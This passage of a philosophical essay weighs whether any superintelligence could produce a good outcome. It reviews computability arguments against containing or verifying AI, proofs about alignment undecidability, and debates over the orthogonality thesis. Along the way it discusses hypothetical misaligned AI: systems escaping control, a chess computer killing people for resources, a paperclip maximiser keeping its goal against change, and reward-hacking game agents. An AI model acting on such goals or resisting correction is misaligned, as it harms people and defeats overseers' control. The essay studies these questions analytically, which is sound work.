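The two definitions of friendly AI also set very different standards for the outcome. If human governments would have started a nuclear war, an AI that is friendly in sense (i) will start one too. One commenter objected that human organisations are misaligned, citing dictatorship, corruption and absurd projects such as pyramids and genocides. Roko replied that the most important thing is to get an outcome with AI equal to the one people would get without it. This is similar to mishka's standard that an aligned AI "does not make things notably worse".

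Showing that the outcome is "no worse" is enough to refute the claim that every superintelligence would be a catastrophe for a world that would otherwise have been fine. That standard is too low for people who want superintelligence to cure diseases, and it offers little reassurance if the world is heading for catastrophe anyway.

Sense (ii) is more ambitious, but it allows any $U$, including one that rewards suffering. An optimist must therefore add that $U$ gives high scores to good outcomes, and it's not clear that human preferences are coherent enough to define such a function. A commenter on the 2024 proof quoted the AI researcher Richard Ngo's remark that "there's no canonical way to scale me up". There may be many ways to extend a person's preferences to situations they have never considered, and no reason to prefer one of them. Sense (i) avoids this problem because it compares what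 the AI produces with what human government would have produced, regardless of anyone's preferences.

mishka also objected that Roko's 2024 proof is about reaching a state, while people want a process that stays good. A world in which nobody starves on 1 January 2100 isn't much of an achievement if there is a famine in February. Roko answered that the same arguments work for processes, and for a limited period this is right. If the world has $N$ possible states and we consider $T$ moments, there are at most $N^T$ possible histories. That number is finite, so one history is the best or several tie.

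There may be no best history over unlimited time. If a wine's quality after $n$ years is $1 - 1/n$, then whenever you drink it, you would have done better to wait. But you can still drink very good wine, and an existence proof needs only a history that is good enough. The example also has to keep working forever, which rules out a finite table that never reuses its entries, since it would eventually run out.

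Calling superintelligence "compatible" with a good outcome may mean that it causes the outcome or only that the two can coexist. drocta thought that a system might have to cause the good outcome to count as aligned. Roko's copies do cause it, since they run the world. mishka's self-restraining system causes it only in the sense that it could have done harm and chose not to.

Some pessimists deny that superintelligence and a good outcome can exist together. mishka did not believe this but described how it might be true. Suppose that certain experiments in quantum gravity destroy everything nearby, although anyone who estimated the risk reasonably beforehand would conclude that they were safe. Humans might never be clever enough to attempt them, but even a careful superintelligence might go ahead. Good outcomes would then be possible, but perhaps only in worlds without superintelligence. Roko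 insisted that there must still be an AI that avoids the danger. mishka agreed that there might be one but did not think the 2024 proof had shown it.

A real machine also affects the world through its heat, its use of power and the time it takes. The commenter who raised this against the 2024 proof added that the size of these effects matters less than the circularity they create. The best action depends on the state of the world, which depends partly on how the machine works out that action. For example, if a flood is due in 40 minutes, a machine that needs an hour to find the perfect evacuation plan should settle for a worse one that it can find in time.

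This exposes a gap in the argument about human copies, because the strong Turing test compares only the information that humans and machines output. With present AI chips, $10^{15}$ operations a second take very roughly a kilowatt. Ten billion copies would need about 10 terawatts, around three times the electricity the world now generates. Producing that much power could change how the world turned out even if every copy passed the test. Much better hardware would probably solve the problem, since a human brain needs only about 20 watts, but we would have to assume such hardware in the proof.

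### Outcomes that people lack the concepts to judge

People may also be unable to recognise a good outcome when a system is far more capable than they are. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considers AI whose cognitive abilities exceed ours roughly as much as ours exceed an ant's. It would probably have options that no human could think of. Nobody can give an example of such an option, so he writes seven short fictional memoirs by humans whom ants have somehow aligned with ant interests.

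In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. When a disease strikes the colonies, the humans have no idea what to do, because they have never studied anything except their tasks. In the second, the humans are free to act as they like and get great satisfaction from killing anteaters. They cover much of the land with anteater farms, which the ants can't understand, and release the anteaters next to the colonies in order to spear them.

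Other memoirs restrict what the humans may do. Humans who may only give information can tell the ants where predators are but can't explain infectious disease. Those who may only take actions that ants recognise can lead an infected ant away from its colony but can't use an antifungal drug.

In the sixth memoir, the humans must leave the ants' way of life alone but are otherwise free. They fill Mars with laboratories and work on protecting the ants from new diseases, meteorites and eventually the ageing sun. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some of them would like to travel at close to the speed of light, to watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question is meaningful, because ants that could understand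 such things would no longer be the same kind of creature.

The memoirs are hardest to reconcile with an existence proof that superintelligence can bring about the best reachable outcome. If people can't understand most of the options, their preferences may not rank them, and then none is best by human standards. A proof with a weaker conclusion can avoid this problem. In the sixth memoir, the ants are safe and live as they always have, which they would surely consider a good outcome if they were able to judge it. Conitzer has reservations about devoting the universe to one species and suspects that the ants might have liked to see other planets, but he accepts that some people would settle for such an outcome.

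He also suggests that many alignment researchers have a more modest AI in mind. It might be only somewhat better than the best humans, so that people could follow its reasoning with enough effort, or it might be vastly better only at certain things, such as engineering. Roko's copies are modest too, since a human could think of anything they think of. That makes their outcome easier to judge, but we learn little from them about the kind of AI that worries Conitzer.

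For AI of that kind, Conitzer thinks a lot depends on moral realism, the view that there are facts about right and wrong. If there are, a superintelligence might discover them and act on them even where people could not understand them, and "good outcome" would have a definite meaning beyond the limits of human concepts. But he points out that the right thing might be to let humanity gradually go extinct and fill the universe with a society of lizards. This example would convince few people that superintelligence can turn out well.

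## Testing an impossibility proof: arguments from computability

The best-known formal arguments for the impossibility claim come from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a program can solve. They rely on two twentieth-century theorems, neither of which is about AI.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs halt and others run forever. A program that counts down from 10 to 0 halts. Another program searches for positive whole numbers with $a^n + b^n = c^n$ and $n > 2$, and halts if it finds some. It never halts, but proving this means proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years. The halting problem is to write one program that determines, for every program and every input, whether that program halts on that input.

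Alan Turing proved in 1936 that nobody can write it:

1. Suppose there is such a program, $H$. Given any program $p$ and input $i$, it always finishes and correctly outputs "halts" or "runs forever".
2. Write a new program, $D$, whose input is the text of a program $p$. $D$ uses $H$ to find out whether $p$ halts when its input is its own text.
3. If $H$ outputs "halts", $D$ goes into an endless loop. If $H$ outputs "runs forever", $D$ halts.
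4. Now give $D$ its own text. If $H$ outputs "halts", $D$ runs forever, and if $H$ outputs "runs forever", $D$ halts. $H$ is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to almost any question about what programs do. His theorem covers properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, such as "outputs 7 for every input". If some programs have such a property and others don't, no program can determine, for every program, whether it has the property.

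The proof turns the question back into the halting problem. To find out whether $p$ halts on $i$, we can write a program that runs $p$ on $i$, ignores the result, and then outputs 7 whatever its own input is. This new program outputs 7 for every input if $p$ halts on $i$, and never outputs anything if $p$ runs forever. So a test for "outputs 7 for every input" would solve the halting problem, and the same trick works for other properties.

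Rice's theorem rules out only a method that works for every program. A question about programs is "undecidable" if no such method exists. Fox (2024) stresses in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that the theorem doesn't imply that there is a particular program nobody can assess. It also doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it is under 100 lines long.

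### A general test for harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied this reasoning to harm. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published their paper in 2021. They consider a control program that lets a machine act if, and only if, its action won't harm humans. Such a program needs a test for harm, and they prove that no general test exists:

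1. Suppose a program, Harm, always finishes and correctly outputs whether running a given program on a given input would harm humans.
2. Take any program $p$ and input $i$. Write a program called HaltHarm that runs $p$ on $i$ in isolation from the outside world and then, if $p$ halts, does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm harms humans if $p$ halts on $i$, and otherwise harms nobody.
4. Running Harm on HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether $p$ halts on $i$. Since no program can do this for every $p$ and $i$, Harm can't exist.

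The proof is valid. It requires only one act that everyone agrees is harmful, and agreement that an isolated calculation is not harmful, so it doesn't need an exact definition of "harm".

### A definition that a laptop meets

The proof so far is about programs in general, so Alfonseca and colleagues need a definition to connect it with superintelligence. They begin with Bostrom's phrase about being smarter than the best human brains. For the proof, however, they define a superintelligent machine as a programmable machine that acts on the outside world and whose program can simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

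An ordinary laptop with enough memory meets this definition, and a person comes close. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, "subject to strict discipline", is in effect a universal machine.

An impossibility proof can start from a definition this broad if it states a condition that every superintelligence must meet. Being able to run any program may be such a condition. But the proof would then also need the premise that nothing that can run any program has good outcomes, and laptops are a counterexample.

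Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove that launching a smartphone app won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day without incident. They doubt that people could be as relaxed about a superintelligence, but they concede that computability theory can't settle the matter. The reason for worrying more about a superintelligence than about a phone has to come from outside that theory.

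They also use Rice's theorem to argue that people may not know when superintelligence has arrived, because no program can test for it. Fox replies that Rice's theorem covers only what a program outputs, while intelligence also depends on how the program works. People would have thought ChatGPT less intelligent if it had given the same answers but taken a year over each one. A general test for intelligence may still be impossible, because some properties that depend on how a program works are also undecidable.

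A speed requirement also affects whether testers can check for harm. Suppose a system must answer within a week to count as superintelligent. Testers could run an isolated copy for a week, by which time it would have either answered or missed the deadline. The halting problem wouldn't prevent them from checking the answer, though they would still have to recognise a harmful one. The DeepMind definition's speed requirement sets this kind of deadline.

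### Why "no general test" doesn't mean "no safe system"

A better definition of "superintelligence" would not rescue the argument, because it has a second gap. Let $t$ range over programs that test other systems. The theorem and the impossibility claim are, respectively:

$$\neg\exists t\,\forall x\,\big(t \text{ outputs "safe" for } x \leftrightarrow G(x)\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \forall x\,\big(S(x) \rightarrow \neg G(x)\big).$$

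The theorem is about tests, while the impossibility claim is about the systems themselves. No definition of $S$ ("is superintelligent") will make the claim follow from the theorem, because $S$ doesn't appear in the theorem.

A stronger theorem, that no program can tell harmful superintelligences from harmless ones, would refute the impossibility claim. If every superintelligence were harmful, a program that always output "harmful" would be right every time, so the stronger theorem could be true only if some superintelligences were harmless. The actual theorem doesn't have this consequence, because it covers all programs, and the harmless ones might all be like the program in a pocket calculator.

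Containment doesn't require a perfect test either. A doorman who admits only people on the guest list will keep burglars out of a party without being able to recognise one, though he will also turn away some harmless people. Similarly, a control program could block every action that it can't verify as safe within an hour. Alfonseca and colleagues rule out a control program that blocks all harmful actions and no others, but not one that also blocks some harmless actions.

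They set aside formal verification, the practice of proving that a particular program behaves as it should, because it works only for restricted kinds of program. A superintelligence, they argue, would be written in a general-purpose language and would have to deal with problems like epidemics and climate change. Such a system may well be far too hard to verify. But some programs written in a general-purpose language are easy to verify, such as a single line that prints "hello".

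### Aligned programs that anyone can list

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, show that undecidability is compatible with having plenty of aligned systems. They assume that there is a judge, a program that takes an AI's input and output and either approves or rejects the output. An AI is aligned if the judge approves its output for every input. By Rice's theorem, no program can tell for every AI whether it is aligned in this sense. But it is easy to build AIs that are:

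1. Take any model that always halts, such as a neural network with a fixed number of layers.
2. Run it on the input and give the result to the judge.
3. If the judge approves, output the result. If not, output a fallback answer that the judge approves for that input.

Suppose a model recommends daily doses of paracetamol to adults, and a judge approves only doses of up to 4 grams and the answer "ask a doctor". If the model recommends 6 grams, the judge rejects it and the system outputs "ask a doctor". The system as a whole is aligned however bad the model is. A program can also list infinitely many such systems, for example by adding more and more layers to the model's network.

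The judge must be a program that always reaches a verdict, rejects at least one output, and approves at least one output for every input. A judge of paracetamol doses can easily meet these conditions. It is much harder to write a judge that approves an output only if it leads to a good outcome, and Melo and colleagues leave that problem aside. Their judge looks at one output at a time, so a harmful plan could pass if each step looked harmless. They warn that the guarantee can fail when a model runs in a loop, as AI agents do, and suggest limiting the number of steps.

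The construction refutes the inference from "alignment is undecidable" to "no system is aligned", since it yields an aligned system even though alignment is undecidable. To prove the existence claim, an optimist would still have to show that a judge of good outcomes is possible. They would also have to show that the system remains superintelligent after filtering, since a judge that approves only "I don't know" makes any model safe but useless.

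In reply, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) defines an AGI as a system that can run any program and modify itself without limit. On this view, people can in principle check a single finite system exhaustively, but a guarantee for an AGI must also cover whatever it turns itself into next. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the next modification will preserve its safety status, and concludes that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate.

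That conclusion is too strong. The proof assumes a method of self-modification that turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Suppose a system keeps Melo and colleagues' filter but replaces its inner model every night with another that always halts. Every version is aligned by their definition, so the proof doesn't apply to this system. Gumbau Mezquita also acknowledges that the result doesn't imply that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe.

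### Yampolskiy's case

Yampolskiy has probably done more than anyone to argue that such theorems matter for superintelligence. With Mario Brcic, he collected dozens of them from logic, control theory, economics and ethics in a survey, *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021). The survey also covers the theorems' weaknesses. For example, its table has the note "definition of superhuman?" next to a proof that superhuman AI is unpredictable.

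The table describes Yampolskiy's own proof that AI is uncontrollable as holding "under degenerate conditions". The proof concerns a kind of control in which the AI takes every order literally, and it depends on orders that refer to themselves. For instance, nobody can obey or disobey the order "Disobey this order". Brcic and Yampolskiy admit that the same proof rules out perfect control over humans, and even over oneself, and people manage to live with both limits. The survey concludes that nobody can have a 100% guarantee of safety, but that probabilistic guarantees are attainable.

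Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) claims that even if somebody could construct a safe system, proving it safe "would still be impossible". This is a serious objection to the know-how claim, because people who can't tell whether a system is safe have a good reason not to switch it on. But it doesn't rule out that a safe system might exist.

His more recent case relies less on theorems. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs it from a podcast interview, in which he compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more while modifying itself and dealing with malicious people. The software might also store parts of its code where nobody checking it could reach them, and there would be no second chance after a fatal mistake.

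If a system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of a century without one is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, and the chance of a thousand years without one is about 0.004%. Any annual risk above zero, however small, makes catastrophe almost certain eventually if it stays constant.

But the risk might fall. If it starts at 1% and halves every year, the total risk over all future years is at most

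$$1\% + 0.5\% + 0.25\% + \dots = 2\%.$$

Perpetual motion machines are impossible because they would break the laws of thermodynamics, but nobody has found a law that prevents AI risk from falling. Not every bug causes a catastrophe, either. The poor record of human programmers is good evidence about the software people are likely to write, and so about the forecast, but it is much weaker evidence about all possible programs.

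### Newer results about testing and checking

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) is the most recent defence of the view that alignment is unsolvable. Großmann argues that even if people agree on a precise target, building or certifying a system that meets it in open-ended conditions is "generally infeasible". He cites theorems by Alfonseca and colleagues, among others, but notes that they concern the worst case and don't show that every restricted system is hard to verify. He also argues that individually aligned AIs may do harm collectively, for example through competition. That is a good reason to judge outcomes for society as a whole, but the possibility of harm doesn't prove the impossibility claim.

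Among the results he cites is one by Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*. She defines an AI as a function from inputs to outputs and calls it aligned if it scores highly enough across all inputs. She argues that no verification procedure can have all three of these properties, though it can have any two:

- It never certifies a misaligned system.
- It never rejects an aligned one.
- It always finishes reasonably quickly.

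Her main example is a tiny system that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold. The system is aligned if it outputs 1 for at least 95% of inputs, so it is aligned with a threshold of 0.04 but not with a threshold of 0.06. A tester who tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 gets the same outputs in both cases, and so has to reject the aligned system to avoid certifying the misaligned one.

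This argument assumes that the tester sees only outputs. Anyone who could read the threshold in the code would know the answer. The argument also doesn't show that aligned systems are impossible, because one of the two systems in the example is aligned. Agarwal adds that the language models now in use have limited memory and precision, so undecidability doesn't strictly apply to them. For these systems the obstacle is that some checks would take far too long.

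*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) is about an AI that considers replacing itself with a better version. No program can decide for every candidate replacement whether it is a strict improvement. The proof constructs a candidate that runs the deciding program on itself, then behaves badly if the program accepts it and well if the program rejects it. A cautious AI that rejected this candidate would miss an improvement but come to no harm.

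*The Alignment Trap* (2025) sets out five barriers to alignment. Two of them, "Can't Find It" and "Can't Check It", concern people's ability to find or verify a safe system. Such a system could exist even if nobody could do either.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) defines general intelligence relative to a particular mix of tasks and argues that claims about AGI are "formally ill-posed" if they don't specify the mix. By that standard, "no AGI can turn out well" is ill-posed unless it is meant to cover every mix.

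### Newer results about the systems themselves

A theorem about what AI systems can do, rather than what people can test, has a better chance of supporting the impossibility claim. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at once, using strict definitions of all three. A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

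In the simplest case, the system $A$ always finishes, and its task is to determine whether programs halt. We can write a program that runs $A$ on the program's own text, loops forever if $A$ outputs "halts", and halts otherwise. An accurate $A$ can't output "halts", because the program would then loop forever. So the program halts. People who trust $A$ to be accurate can prove this by the same reasoning, but $A$ can never give that answer.

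This excludes a superintelligence that never makes a false claim, is trusted never to make one, and matches humans on every problem. But Bostrom's definition requires superiority only in virtually all domains, so a superintelligence can fail on a few puzzles about itself. People fail on similar puzzles. If Anna never says the sentence "Anna never says this sentence", the sentence is true, and everyone except Anna can say it truthfully. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their theorem doesn't rule out systems that meet looser versions of the three standards.

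*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which catastrophe is possible even though researchers can enforce strong guarantees of alignment. In one illustration, a system values both meals prepared and customer satisfaction, but gets its highest score by sacrificing satisfaction completely. To see how this can happen, suppose the score is $3m + s$, where $m$ stands for meals and $s$ for satisfaction, and the two can add up to at most 10. The best choice is $m = 10$ and $s = 0$. If the score is $m \times s$ instead, the best choice is 5 of each. The model is a warning about systems that optimise very hard for a slightly wrong goal, but it doesn't show that every system causes a catastrophe.

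Yao (2025), *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, makes the most sweeping claim, arguing that every useful universal approximator must fail catastrophically. A universal approximator is a system, such as a large enough neural network, that can approximate any continuous function. If "catastrophically" had its ordinary meaning, Yao's claim would come very close to the impossibility claim.

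In Yao's paper, a catastrophe is a large change in output caused by a small change in input. Many harmless systems have catastrophes in this sense, and some need them to work properly. A thermostat turns the heating on when the temperature drops from 19.1 to 18.9 degrees. A good assistant should respond very differently to "delete the files" and "don't delete the files".

The proof itself also has problems. It uses a theorem by Hassler Whitney to argue that almost every smooth function has such instabilities nearly everywhere. This seems to be a mistake, since in Whitney's classic theorem about maps from one plane to another, the singularities of a typical map lie only along curves. Even if almost every function were unstable, some would not be. Yao also argues that a universal approximator must behave catastrophically because it can approximate catastrophic functions. The same reasoning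 would imply that it must always give the same answer, because it can also approximate a constant function.

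## Checking that "intelligence" keeps one meaning through an argument

Yao's proof uses "catastrophe" in a sense that fits a thermostat. The best-known argument that superintelligence endangers humanity may have a similar problem with the word "intelligence". The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct it like this:

1. Singularity claim: people may realistically build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
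2. Orthogonality thesis: any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it might wipe out humanity.

The name "orthogonality thesis" comes from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He pictures intelligence and goals as two perpendicular axes of a graph, with a possible agent at more or less every point. One such agent is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake.

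The conclusion is much weaker than the impossibility claim, since a good outcome is still possible when there is a risk of disaster. The orthogonality thesis even supports the existence claim, if "intelligence" is used in the right sense.

### Two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. In the singularity claim, a superintelligence has much more of the same kind of intelligence that people have, which Müller and Cannon call general intelligence. It lets people step back from what they are doing and ask whether the goal is worth pursuing.

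In the orthogonality thesis, intelligence means only skill at reaching a given goal. Bostrom describes it as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Müller and Cannon call this instrumental intelligence. A chess program has some of this intelligence because it finds good ways to win, but it doesn't evaluate whether winning matters.

With these meanings written in, the first premise is that a system with superhuman *general* intelligence would escape control, and the second is that any level of *instrumental* intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises don't show that a system with superhuman general intelligence could have bad goals.

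Even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, what can accompany instrumental intelligence may not be able to accompany general intelligence. Similarly, a person can have any level of skill at arithmetic and know no history. A good general education includes arithmetic, but it doesn't follow that someone with a good general education can know no history.

The argument is valid only if "intelligence" has the same meaning in both premises. Müller and Cannon try each meaning in turn and conclude that one premise always becomes false or at least very doubtful.

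### General intelligence in both premises

If "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout, the orthogonality thesis implies that a system far better than people at everything, including thinking about what to aim for, could still have any goal. Müller and Cannon find this hard to believe. People who grew up with the goal of counting grains of sand could think it over and give it up, and Müller and Cannon ask why a superintelligence couldn't do the same.

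They consider four answers: intelligent agents can't reflect on their goals, can but wouldn't, would reflect but never revise them, or would revise them but not act on the new ones. They object that people sometimes do reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revised goals.

This objection is too weak to refute the orthogonality thesis, which requires only that *some* possible general intelligence has the bad goal. Some people give up bad goals, but that doesn't show that every general intelligence would. Plenty of clever people have thought hard about their lives and stayed cruel. Müller and Cannon read the thesis as denying "any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals", but Bostrom's wording is compatible with every superintelligence having that ability.

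Müller and Cannon also discuss two assumptions that might rescue the thesis. The first is relativism, the view that any goal is as good as any other, which would leave nothing to discover by reflection. They reply that people who warn of existential risk have neither stated nor defended this assumption. The second is that a superintelligence might see that its goal is wrong but have no motivation to change it. Müller and Cannon accept that this is possible, but they want an argument for it.

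Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replies that the orthogonality thesis already allowed for this. The thesis is about how intelligence relates to final goals, not to moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write better ethics papers than any philosopher and have no interest in following the advice in them, just as an atheist can be an expert on Catholic doctrine without following it.

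### Instrumental intelligence in both premises

If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout the argument, Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis but doubt the singularity claim. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is superhuman at its task and threatens nobody. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that realises it would play better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity, and might kill people to get them. But the computer would first have to consider the world beyond the chessboard, which Müller and Cannon regard as a mark of general intelligence.

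They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They then imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo that thinks of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, and ask why, if it can think of that, it couldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

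In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal. The general's decision to withdraw, for example, serves the goal of winning the war. Similarly, a system whose goal is to make paperclips has good reason to learn about electricity, people and politics.

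Häggström answers the question about Go by distinguishing between being able to consider a thought and believing it. A superintelligent Go player could consider any thought that people can, including "killing all humans has negative utility". But greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the thought is false and the player will reject it. If it means more suffering than pleasure, the player may well believe the thought but has no reason to care.

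This is a good answer. A system has to take a wide view of the world to be dangerous, but taking a wide view isn't the same as having a different goal.

Müller and Cannon later discussed their paper on an internet forum. They said they were looking for a sound argument that AI is an existential risk, and stressed that they were not denying that it is one. They also thought that people who rely on instrumental intelligence should describe in more detail a machine that has only that kind. One reader objected that most people who worry about AI believe only that superintelligence *could* escape control. Müller and Cannon confirmed that they had meant it definitely would, and conceded that the argument might not require this.

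They also restated the argument: if there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent system that is both out of human control and able to have any goals, then there is an existential risk, and there is such a prospect. This version doesn't equivocate, because it describes one system with both properties. The remaining disagreement is about whether one system could have both.

### Would a superintelligence keep a bad goal?

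Häggström quickly dismisses two of the four answers about reflection. A superintelligence must be able to reflect on its goals, or it would be worse than people at something important. It must also act on whatever goals it has, because an AI's goals are by definition what it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often it would reflect on its final goals, but thinks it would rarely revise them.

His reason is that a system needs some standard for comparing goals, and the standard it already has is its current goal. Suppose a system makes 10 paperclips a day, has 100 days left, and is considering whether to switch to preserving ecosystems tomorrow. Let $s_t$ be the state of the world on day $t$, and let $U_0$ be the system's present goal, which counts the paperclips made that day. It compares the two plans by

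$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} U_0(s_t).$$

Keeping the goal scores 1,000 and switching scores 10, so the system keeps it.

A paperclip maximiser would switch goals if that led to more paperclips. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI that can read the maximiser's code threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. It also offers to build and maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden, if the maximiser agrees, which it promptly does.

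The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the system couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it could, its goal would always have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal", rather than just "make paperclips". He admits that this answer is slightly circular, because it assumes that a system can have a stable final goal.

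Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints on the first day but doesn't press the button, so on the second day she no longer wants the wall blue and leaves it unfinished. On their view, she never fails to pursue a goal while she has it.

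A critic in the online discussion of the paper replied that Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button. She still wants a blue wall at that moment, and she knowingly chooses something that will prevent it. This is right if she judges the whole future by the goal she has now, as Häggström's system does. Another kind of agent judges each day by the goal it has on that day:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} U_t(s_t).$$

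An agent like this loses nothing by dropping a goal. As another commenter pointed out, it would want to switch immediately to goals that are very easy to achieve.

So not every possible agent has a reason to keep its goals. But the orthogonality thesis requires only one possible agent that keeps a given goal, and Southan, Ward and Semler don't claim that agents would in fact drop their goals.

Dung adds some evidence from present AI. In reinforcement learning, developers train a system to earn as much reward as possible, and they can choose almost any rule for giving rewards. Some systems trained on video games have become very skilled at pursuing a pointless goal, collecting points by moving in circles forever instead of playing the game as intended. Dung considers it an open question whether developers could also use almost any reward to train a system that can do a wide range of difficult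 real-world tasks.

### Could moral truth change its mind?

Häggström accepts that his argument would fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and any such agent that knew them would act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it held, a paperclip maximiser would become moral once it was clever enough. He is sceptical of the Tall Order but doesn't give it a probability of zero, so the possibility reduces the risk from superintelligence without removing it.

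These views have substantial support among metaethicists, the philosophers who study the nature of morality. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of them accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards moral internalism. In its strong form, internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it.

But Dung argues that even strong internalism doesn't make a superintelligence moral, because it only restricts what counts as a moral judgement and not what a machine can do. Internalists know that some people talk competently about right and wrong without caring about either, and say that these people aren't making genuine moral judgements. They could say the same about a superintelligence that announced that killing is wrong and then killed everyone.

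### What the orthogonality thesis implies about good superintelligence

The orthogonality thesis is itself an existence claim, or rather a whole family of them, one for each combination of intelligence and goal. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, stresses that it is about what the space of possible designs contains, not about every design. Some designs can have only certain kinds of goal. In symbols, where $\ell$ is a level of intelligence and $g$ is a goal, the thesis is

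$$\forall \ell\;\forall g\;\exists x\,\big(\text{Level}(x)=\ell \,\wedge\, \text{Goal}(x)=g\big).$$

Now let $\ell$ be a superintelligent level and let $g$ be the goal of keeping people safe, healthy and free. If the thesis is true without exception, some possible superintelligence has that goal. Yudkowsky thinks the thesis matters partly because it implies that a nice AI is possible, and partly because it implies that an AI won't automatically be nice if its builders make a mistake.

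So anyone who uses the unrestricted thesis to argue that superintelligence is dangerous can't also hold that every superintelligence must have bad goals. Arguing for the existence claim from this thesis avoids the main gap in Roko's proof, because the thesis's example is superintelligent from the start.

But Bostrom wrote "more or less" any goal, and there are exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a system with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Yudkowsky also excludes contradictory goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even, and goals that nobody could work out how to pursue. Keeping people safe and healthy doesn't seem to be one of these exceptions.

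But once the orthogonality thesis has exceptions, an optimist has to show that good goals aren't among them. Yudkowsky reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers it a significant possibility, though not the most likely one, that only some goals stay stable when a powerful AI reflects on itself and that human-friendly goals are not among them. The thesis could then be true of a goal like making paperclips but not of kindness.

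One of Yudkowsky's arguments for the thesis makes this seem less likely. Suppose aliens paid people a million dollars for every paperclip they made. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips, so a system that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason in the same way. The argument applies equally to good goals. If a superintelligence could work out how to look after people in return for payment, another could use the same plans because it wanted people to do well. The argument leaves open whether the second system would keep wanting this.

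Yudkowsky also argues from the number of possible minds. If a million bits are enough to describe a mind, there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible descriptions, so it would be surprising if none of those minds had a given property. This is a weaker argument, because no number of candidates is enough if the property is impossible. For example, there are infinitely many even numbers greater than 2, but none of them is prime.

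### From good goals to good outcomes

A superintelligence with a good goal might still fail to achieve it because of bad luck or a rival's interference. The ultimatum in Häggström's example also works in reverse. A paperclip maximiser could threaten to kill a billion people unless a kind superintelligence adopted its goal, and the kind one might agree in order to save them.

To prove the existence claim, an optimist therefore also needs the premise that at least one superintelligence with a good goal achieves that goal. This is fairly plausible, since a superintelligence is by definition very good at achieving goals, and the optimist can choose an example that has no rivals. The same claim about every superintelligence with a good goal would be much harder to defend.

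The word "good" can also change meaning between a superintelligence's goal and the outcome. Häggström recalls Bostrom's example of hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per kilogram. If the right thing to do is always to maximise pleasure, a perfectly moral superintelligence would have a strong reason to turn everything into hedonium, including people, whose brains produce pleasure very inefficiently. Its goal would be morally good, but most people wouldn't call the outcome good.

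Bostrom suggested a compromise that leaves the Milky Way to people and animals and turns about a hundred billion other galaxies into hedonium. An existence proof can avoid the problem more simply by using human welfare as the standard for both the goal and the outcome.

### Definitions that include moral insight

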